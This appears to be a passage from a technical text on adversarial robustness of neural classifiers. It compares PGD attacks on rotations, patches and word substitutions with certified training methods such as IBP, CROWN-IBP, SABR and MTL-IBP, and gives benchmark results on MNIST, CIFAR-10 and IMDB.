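Modestly improving the search added 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network still classified 92.4% of images correctly after one random transformation, so the 69.2% shows that ten guesses in training were far from the worst case. None of these networks was trained with PGD on rotations, so the results test PGD as an attack but don't show what PGD training would have achieved. *Invariance-inducing regularization* also uses a spatial form of PGD in training and discusses why that form's value as a defence differs from its value as an attack.

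### Patches in any position

A patch attacker may replace every pixel inside a small square and choose where the square goes. If the position is fixed, the permitted changes form a box, which PGD can search as usual. A 5-by-5 patch in a CIFAR-10 photograph has 75 values, each between 0 and 1.

The loss has no gradient with respect to the patch's position, because the position can only change by whole pixels. Moving the patch one pixel to the right uncovers a column of five original pixels and covers five others, and the loss can jump. An attacker can use the gradient with respect to the patch's contents to choose what to paint at the current position, but not to tell whether another position would be better.

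Such a patch has only 28 × 28 = 784 possible positions, so an attacker can try them all. Running 20 steps of PGD at each takes 15,680 gradients per image, which is feasible for a test but very slow if repeated at every step of training. A faster training attack might pick positions at random. If only eight of the 784 positions allowed a successful attack, 20 random picks would include at least one of them about 19% of the time.

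Even if an attack tries every patch position, PGD can stop at a poor local maximum in the right one, because it has to search the full range of pixel values from black to white. The highest loss it finds is therefore only a lower bound on the worst case. The same problem arises when an attack combines rotations with small per-pixel changes by running PGD for each of 775 transformations. Engstrom and colleagues used a simpler combination and found that the two kinds of change lowered accuracy roughly additively.

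### Word substitutions

Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. A classifier usually turns each word into a list of numbers, called its word vector, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. But a step along the gradient normally ends at a vector that doesn't belong to any word, so no text can produce it.

A gradient-guided search can still use the slope to choose among real words. It estimates the effect of replacing one word with another as

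(new word vector − old word vector) · gradient

and tries the replacement with the highest estimate. This works if the loss is nearly linear between the two words. Suppose each word has a single number as its vector and the harmful score is the function h from the toy problem. The original word is at −0.1, where the slope is −0.5, and it has two synonyms, at −0.6 and 1.0. The estimated changes in the score are +0.25 and −0.55, so the search picks the first synonym, and the score rises to a harmless 0.3. The second would have raised it to 0.8, enough for a misclassification. Trying both words would have revealed this at once.

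When a text is short and few changes are allowed, researchers can test every possible version. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) give the example of an eight-token film comment, "you 've seen them a million times .", which has 2,951 possible versions with up to three typos from neighbouring keys. They trained classifiers on perturbations found by HotFlip, a gradient-guided search, and compared HotFlip's results with those of an exhaustive search. One of their main findings is that adversarial training is weak under exhaustive verification.

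Longer texts have too many possible versions to search exhaustively. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let an attacker replace every word of a film review with one of up to eight similar words. The median review in the IMDB collection then has 10^31 versions, and the review with the most has 10^271. The changes can look trivial. One normally trained classifier's prediction for a review changed when "found" became "discovered" in "I've finally found a movie worse than".

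Treating all similar words as identical would remove the attacker's options, but it would also group words that are connected through a chain of similar words. In a vocabulary of 50,000, over 19,000 words would end up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Jia and colleagues found upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy, the accuracy under the worst-case attack. The upper bound came from a genetic search, which repeatedly alters and recombines a population of 60 candidate texts, and the lower bound came from a provable bound on the loss over all substitutions. They trained some networks to make that provable bound small, and others on four random variations of each review. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 IMDB reviews for a convolutional classifier.

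| Training | Genetic search | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| standard | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| random variations | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| provable bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |

For the network trained on the bound, the genetic search missed harmful substitutions on at most eight of the 1,000 reviews, so a search can come very close to the worst case even among 10^31 versions. For the network trained on random variations, the bound is so loose that true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%. The genetic search may be less accurate on this network, because it either broke the bound-trained network by changing a couple of words or failed, while other networks often broke only after many changes.

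The genetic search uses no gradients, so these figures do not measure how much a gradient-guided search misses. Jia and colleagues left out adversarial training because searching at every training step would have been too slow. The genetic search took over three hours for 1,000 reviews, compared with five seconds for the certificates. Jia and colleagues do report that a slower, more thorough search at test time still fooled models that Ebrahimi and colleagues had trained on character changes with a fast heuristic attack.

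Researchers can apply PGD to text by letting it search a continuous region that fills the space between the permitted words. The region contains every permitted text, so the maximum loss over it is at least as high as the worst case for text. But PGD isn't guaranteed to find that maximum. It may find a point that fools the network but doesn't correspond to any text. It may also find only a point that doesn't fool the network, even though a permitted text elsewhere in the region would.

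Later work has raised the certified figures. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on YELP, a collection of business reviews. It also notes that the kind of bound Jia and colleagues used becomes too loose for BERT, a much deeper language model. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes other certificates that do not depend on the network's structure. Adversarial training of large language models has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because the possible texts are discrete and too numerous to list.

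### Whether a better search restores the claim

In all these threat sets, PGD is better at refining a perturbation than at choosing the pixels, angle or patch position to start from. Following the gradient can lead to the worst case if that choice is roughly right, but a poor choice leaves PGD at a local maximum that no small step can escape. With an l1 limit, a poor choice matters less because the attacker can gradually shift the changes from some pixels to others, and a better gradient attack was enough to find the perturbations PGD missed.

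The network that Croce and Hein trained on l1-APGD had 61.3% accuracy under one run of that attack and 59.7% under five other attacks combined. This 1.6-point gap is about as small as the gaps for per-pixel limits, so the first-order claim holds again for this network and the improved PGD. The same test would have revealed the weakness of the network trained on SLIDE.

Better search also helped with rotations, but there the evidence for robustness doesn't depend on PGD. Grid search, which also counts as a first-order attack, beat a single run of PGD by up to 33 points. The measured robustness is believable because the grid's 775 transformations nearly cover the threat set. A grid search could also find where a patch does the most harm, but not what the patch should contain.

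Neither a finer grid nor more restarts can cover all the possible changes to a long text or to many pixels. A stronger training attack may still produce a more robust network, as it did for rotations, but its failure to find a harmful perturbation is little evidence about the changes it never tried. Jia and colleagues avoided this problem by training on a bound that covers every possible change at once. This lowered their network's accuracy on unaltered reviews to 81%, compared with 89% after normal training.

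## Training on an upper bound of the worst case

PGD training minimizes a lower bound on the inner maximum, whereas Jia and colleagues trained their text classifier on an upper bound. Researchers use the same approach for images and call it certified training. For every network and image,

loss under attack ≤ inner maximum ≤ loss computed from a bound

The left side can fall just because the attack's shortfall grows. In certified training,

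loss in training = inner maximum + slack in the bound

and the slack is never negative. This loss falls when the inner maximum falls or when the bound gets tighter, and the inner maximum can't be higher than the loss that training reports. If the reported loss for an image is below ln 2, the ln 2 guarantee applies to that image.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a small network that still recognized a handwritten eight after 200 steps of PGD with ten restarts at ε = 0.1. An exhaustive search, however, found a permitted perturbation that made the network classify the image as a two. PGD training would treat this image as nearly solved, whereas a bound must account for the harmful perturbation because it covers every point of the box.

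### Interval bound propagation

The simplest bound comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a range for every unit in the network, one layer at a time. Suppose each input x_i of a linear unit lies within r_i of a central value μ_i. The unit computes Σ w_i·x_i + b, so its output has

centre = Σ w_i·μ_i + b, radius = Σ |w_i|·r_i

The radius uses absolute values because the worst case moves each input in whichever direction raises the output. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns a range from l to u into a range from relu(l) to relu(u). These ranges become the inputs of the next layer.

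For the toy function h(d) = 0.5·relu(−d) + 4·relu(d − 0.8), IBP gives the bound that branch and bound started from. The left unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and the right unit's between 0 and 0.2. The interval for h therefore has centre 0.5 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.65 and radius 0.65, so h lies between 0 and 1.3.

The true maximum of h is 0.8, and an unlucky PGD run stops at 0.5. To compare the values as losses, suppose the wrong class leads the correct class by h − 0.6, so the network fails when h exceeds 0.6. The cross-entropy loss is then ln(1 + e^(h − 0.6)).

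| Method | Highest h | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| PGD from d = −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| exact maximum | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| IBP | 1.3 | 1.10 |

PGD's loss is below 0.69, which wrongly suggests that the input is safe. IBP's loss is above 0.69 and rightly gives no guarantee.

PGD training and IBP training also change different weights. At d = −1, where this PGD run stops, the right unit is off, so the gradient with respect to its weight of 4 is zero. PGD training would therefore reduce only the left weight, which is harmless. The IBP bound is the left weight plus 0.2 times the right weight, so every IBP training step reduces both, regardless of where an attack might have started.

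For a real classifier, the training loss is the cross-entropy computed from the lowest possible score of the correct class and the highest possible score of every other class. Gowal and his co-authors get a tighter bound by directly bounding the difference between two scores. Suppose the last hidden unit's value v lies between 0 and 1, the correct class scores 3v and another class scores 2v. Separate bounds allow the correct class to score 0 while the other scores 2, but the difference between the scores is v, which is never negative.

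IBP needs only about two ordinary passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch for normal training, 3.5 for IBP and 8.5 for seven-step PGD. A 2018 method by Wong and others, which trains on tighter linear bounds, took two minutes per epoch.

Training directly on the full bound tends to fail, because the bound on a new network is too loose to give much useful direction. Gowal and his co-authors therefore start with ε = 0 and the ordinary loss on unperturbed images, then gradually raise ε and shift half of the weight to the bound. Their tests showed that the gradual increase in ε was necessary.

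### Linear bounds and CROWN-IBP

IBP's bound of 1.3 is too high because it adds the left unit's maximum, at d = −1, to the right unit's maximum, at d = 1. No single d produces both. A linear relaxation avoids part of this error by recording how each unit depends on the input. If a relu unit's input z runs from a negative l to a positive u, its output lies between two straight lines:

s·z ≤ relu(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

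The upper line joins the two ends of the relu curve, and the lower line may have any slope s from 0 to 1. In the toy problem, the upper lines are 0.5·(1 − d) for the left unit and 0.1·(1 + d) for the right one. With the output weights, this gives

h ≤ 0.25·(1 − d) + 0.4·(1 + d) = 0.65 + 0.15·d

The bound is highest at d = 1, where it equals the exact maximum, 0.8. It is exact here because both output weights are positive and there is only one hidden layer. In deeper networks, errors accumulate from layer to layer.

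CROWN, which the verifiers in the previous sections build on, works backwards from the output. At each relu layer, it replaces each relu with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight that follows. The final bound is a linear function of the image, so its worst case over a box is easy to find. But each line requires a range for its unit, and ordinary CROWN runs a separate backward pass for every unit in every layer to compute these ranges. For a network with L layers of n units, this takes on the order of L × n times as long as an ordinary pass.

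*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proposes CROWN-IBP, a combination of IBP and CROWN that needs less computation. It uses IBP to find the ranges of the hidden units and runs CROWN's backward pass only from the final scores. The computation then grows with the number of classes, which is ten for CIFAR-10, rather than with the number of hidden units. In most of the paper's experiments, training starts with the CROWN-IBP bound, which is tighter at first, and gradually switches to IBP alone.

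Compared with the published IBP bounds, this method raised certified accuracy from 91.8% to 93.0% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and from 44.1% to 54.0% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. Training was also more stable. Plain IBP without any ordinary loss failed to converge on some networks when ε rose quickly.

### What a loose bound costs

A network can be robust even if a bound fails to prove it, and training on the bound then pushes the network to change more than robustness requires. In the toy problem, the input becomes robust as soon as the right weight falls from 4 to 3, because the right peak is then 0.6 high, but the IBP bound would still be 1.1. If the left weight stays at 0.5, the right weight must fall to 0.5 before IBP can prove the input robust. If the steep slope helped the network classify other inputs, the network would lose that ability.

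In a large network, the same pressure keeps weights small and units permanently on or off across the box, which limits the functions the network can represent. Gowal and colleagues trained a network with IBP on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, at ε = 1/255. It was much less accurate than a PGD-trained network, classifying 16.0% of unperturbed images correctly compared with 48.5%, and 9.1% under PGD compared with 30.0%. IBP proved 6.1% of images robust, far above the 0.1% accuracy expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

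The bound is much less loose after training than before it. Gowal and his co-authors compared IBP's certified accuracy with the result of a slow verifier based on mixed-integer programming:

| Dataset and ε | Certified by IBP | Certified by the slow verifier |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.08% | 97.77% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.79% | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.12% | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.56% | 32.04% |

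At 8/255, interval arithmetic proved only half a percentage point less than the verifier. For an arbitrary network, it would usually prove nothing against perturbations this large, but training had produced weights for which this crude bound was nearly sufficient.

This adaptation is specific to the bound used in training. Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network on IBP at ε = 0.3 and certified 89.3% of test images with IBP but only 34.7% with CROWN, which is normally much tighter. CROWN's lower bound on relu may explain the gap. If a unit's input runs from −0.9 to 1, CROWN uses a line of slope 1, which falls to −0.9, while IBP's lower bound is 0 because relu never outputs a negative number. A low certified accuracy can therefore reflect a mismatch between the network and the verifier.

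### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Training on a tighter bound sometimes produces a better network at small ε, but a looser bound can do better at larger ε. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the linear-bound method by Wong and others certified 53.9% of images, against 50.0% for IBP, which uses a looser bound. At 8/255, the linear-bound method certified 21.8% and IBP certified 32.0%. Part of the difference at 8/255 came from additional training on PGD perturbations. Gowal's team told Zhang and co-authors that the IBP network had received this training, and that without it the certified accuracy was 27.1%, still more than five points above the linear-bound result.

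*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), by Jovanović and colleagues, attributes this to how the bound changes during training. Gradient steps work well if a small change in the weights produces a small, predictable change in the loss, but some tight relaxations lack this property.

CROWN's choice of slope can make its bound jump during training. It uses a slope of 1 for the lower line if u is larger than |l| and a slope of 0 otherwise. Suppose l = −1 and a training step raises u from 0.99 to 1.01. The slope jumps from 0 to 1, and the line's lowest value between l and u drops from 0 to −1. The gradient before the step does not reflect this jump. IBP has no such jump, because relu(l) and relu(u) change continuously, with at most a kink. In measurements on a five-layer MNIST network, CROWN had more discontinuities than the other relaxations, which Jovanović and colleagues attribute to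 this switching.

DeepZ, another linear relaxation, trains poorly even though it is continuous and fairly tight, so continuity alone does not make a relaxation good for training. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* reports that DeepZ is highly sensitive from very early in training, which means small changes in the weights can change the bound a lot.

Zhang and colleagues suspected a different cause, that linear bounds restrict the network too strongly. They tracked the weights of one layer on MNIST as ε rose from 0 to 0.3. With Wong and colleagues' method, the weights did not grow, and from about ε = 0.2 they shrank slightly while the certified error rose. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and the error did not rise much. This fits their explanation, but the weights could also shrink because the optimizer is stuck on a difficult loss.

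Recent tuning results support the dependence on ε. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) used automated tuning to set how much of the CROWN bound to keep at the end of CROWN-IBP training. On CIFAR-10, keeping a large share worked best at ε = 2/255, but at 8/255 the share had to be close to zero.

### Between the attack and the bound

PGD's loss is too low and IBP's is too high, so researchers have looked for losses in between. SABR, by Müller and colleagues, computes the IBP bound on a smaller box around a point that PGD has found, moving the box if necessary to keep it within the threat set. A smaller box gives narrower ranges in every layer and so a much tighter bound, but the bound covers only part of the threat set.

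MTL-IBP, by De Palma and colleagues, takes a weighted average of the two losses:

α · (loss from the IBP bound) + (1 − α) · (loss under PGD)

Setting α to 0 gives PGD training, and setting it to 1 gives IBP training. SABR can be adjusted in a similar way by changing the size of its box.

The table shows results for both on the toy problem, with a SABR box half as wide as the threat set and α = 1/3. The exact worst-case loss is 0.80.

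| PGD starts at | PGD | SABR | MTL-IBP | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = −0.3 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| d = 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 1.10 |
| d = 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

When PGD starts at d = 0.4, it doesn't move. SABR's small box then runs from −0.1 to 0.9 and includes the start of the harmful slope, so training can reduce the right weight, which PGD training could not do. When PGD starts at d = −0.3, it moves to the wrong side, so SABR's small box misses the slope completely. MTL-IBP always includes the harmful slope through its IBP part, but its average loss can still be below the true worst case, as it is when PGD starts at d = 0.4.

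A low SABR or MTL-IBP loss therefore does not prove that a network is robust, so these networks need a separate verifier after training. At 2/255, De Palma and colleagues certified 51.4% of CIFAR-10 images for their MTL-IBP network with a fast bound and 63.2% with a complete verifier. At 8/255, the complete verifier raised the share only from 34.6% to 35.4%.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) changes the attack part of the mixed loss. Its method, AD-CERT, first trains a teacher network with PGD. It then trains a student network to give the same class probabilities on perturbed images as the teacher gives on the unperturbed ones, while the IBP term keeps the student's bounds tight. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows, however large that lead already is. The teacher's probabilities set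 a finite target, which may make the two parts of the loss easier to satisfy together.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2026

Researchers had tuned these methods with unequal care, so published figures were hard to compare. CTBench, a 2025 benchmark by Mao, Balauca and Vechev, implemented them in one library and tuned each systematically. Kaulen and colleagues then retuned four of them, with 300 training runs per method and setting, to find the best combinations of clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images) and certified accuracy. They used a seven-layer convolutional network and gave the verifier α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per image.

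At ε = 2/255:

| Method | Clean, CTBench | Certified, CTBench | Clean, re-tuned | Certified, re-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 76.33% | 60.94% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 80.15% | 64.44% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 79.87% | 64.54% |

At this size, the mixed losses give clearly higher certified and clean accuracy than the pure bounds. AD-CERT reached 65.08% certified and 79.21% clean accuracy. Certified accuracy has risen by 15 points since 2018, when Gowal et al. reached 50.0%.

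At ε = 8/255:

| Method | Clean, CTBench | Certified, CTBench | Clean, re-tuned | Certified, re-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 48.51% | 35.28% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 48.25% | 32.59% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| SABR | 52.71% | 35.34% | 56.06% | 34.26% |
| MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | 54.18% | 35.27% |

At ε = 8/255, plain IBP certifies as many images as its successors, which mainly improve clean accuracy. AD-CERT certified 35.84% of images, less than four points above the 2018 result. Kaulen et al. conclude that progress at larger ε has stalled. They treat differences of up to half a point as insignificant because repeated training runs vary by about that much, so AD-CERT's lead may not be real.

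SortNet, which does not use ReLU, did better at this perturbation size, with 40.39% certified and 54.84% clean accuracy. Its design ensures that no class score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel, so a prediction is certified without further calculation if its score leads every other by more than 2ε. But the design is not a general solution, because at 2/255 SortNet reached only 56.94% certified accuracy, well below the mixed losses.

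All the CTBench and re-tuned figures are probably somewhat too high as estimates for new images. Researchers in this field commonly choose their training settings on the test set, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they chose the settings on held-out training images instead, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method. The certificates remain valid for the test images.

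Careful tuning can also raise certified accuracy more than a new method does. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, Melis and colleagues report 28.19% certified accuracy at 1/255 for AD-CERT, compared with 27.73% for MTL-IBP in CTBench. Kaulen and colleagues re-tuned MTL-IBP and reached 30.67%.

Randomized smoothing is an alternative that works with any network and needs no bounds on its layers. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them, and derives a guarantee from how often the network predicts the most common class. There is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.

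### Bound-trained and PGD-trained networks compared

The comparison with PGD training has different results on MNIST and on photographs. In the study by Croce and Hein, the MNIST network with 93.32% certified accuracy and 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack was trained with CROWN-IBP. The 2017 PGD-trained network had 88.50% under AutoAttack. The CROWN-IBP network's certified accuracy is a proven lower limit on its robust accuracy, and it is 4.8 points above the upper limit that AutoAttack sets for the PGD-trained network. No future attack can reverse that order unless the proof contains an error. Clean accuracy was nearly the same, at 98.38% for the CROWN-IBP network and 98.53% for the PGD-trained one.

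Square Attack beat the gradient attacks on this network, as it did on most MNIST networks in that study, but the certificate shows that the best gradient attack overstated robust accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, RobustBench lists a CROWN-IBP network with 44.73% clean accuracy, 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 32.24% certified accuracy. Only 40 of the 10,000 test images withstand AutoAttack without being certified, so the network's robust accuracy is known almost exactly. But the network is weak, since its accuracy on unperturbed images is about the same as the 2017 PGD-trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack, 44.04%, and far below the RobustBench leader's 73.71% under attack.

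These networks differ in size and training data as well as in method. Melis and his co-authors provide a closer comparison, because each AD-CERT student has the same architecture as its PGD-trained teacher:

| Dataset and ε | Teacher, clean | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, clean | Student, AutoAttack | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 98.97% | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
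| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

On MNIST at 0.3, the student's certified accuracy again exceeds the teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack, but only by 0.15 points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the teacher is 5.3 points more accurate under AutoAttack and almost 20 points more accurate on clean images.

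The teacher is probably more robust than the student on CIFAR-10, but this is not proven. The student's robustness has a proof, while the teacher's 41.99% is only an upper limit. For the student to be more robust, new attacks would have to break the teacher on more than 5.3% of all test images, in addition to those that AutoAttack breaks. Attacks published since AutoAttack have lowered the measured robust accuracy of ordinary adversarially trained networks by about 0.1 percentage points.

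Melis and his co-authors report that the teachers' certified accuracy is about zero, because the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are too few to support such a precise estimate. If the verifier could certify a quarter of all images, it would still fail on all ten images in a random sample about 6% of the time.

### Effects on resistance to attacks

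A bound in the training loss might also help a network resist attacks, whether or not anyone verifies it later, but the evidence is mixed. Gowal and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP training gave a lower error under PGD than PGD training did, but a higher error on clean images. They point out that this held only for the network sizes they tried. The best PGD-trained network known at the time had an error of 52.96% under PGD, far below the certified error of 67.96% that they reported for their own best network.

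More recent results for photographs point the other way. Melis and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 student at 2/255 from the same teacher without the IBP term. It had 73.62% accuracy under AutoAttack and 88.64% on clean images, compared with 68.39% and 79.21% for the student trained with the term. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under AutoAttack rose steadily as they reduced the weight of the bound. Certified accuracy also rose at first but fell sharply once the weight was too small to keep the bounds tight, so the best weight for certified accuracy was larger than the best weight for accuracy under AutoAttack.

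Training on a bound could in principle prevent catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse in which a network learns to defeat only its training attack. During a collapse, the loss under the training attack falls while the inner maximum rises, and the bound's loss is always at least as high as the inner maximum. Suppose the attack loss falls from 1.0 to 0.4 while the inner maximum rises to 10, and the bound's loss was 2.0 before the collapse. If the bound has weight α = 0.1 in the mixed loss, the mixed loss rises from 1.10 to at least 1.36, so minimizing it discourages the collapse. With α = 0.01, the mixed loss could fall from 1.01 to about 0.50, in which case minimizing it would still favor the collapse.

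The protection therefore depends on giving the bound enough weight, which lowers accuracy on photographs. Melis and his co-authors varied this weight only between 0.0005 and 0.05 on Tiny ImageNet. Like Kaulen and his co-authors, they aimed for certified accuracy and did not test whether a mixed loss prevents training with a one-step attack from collapsing.
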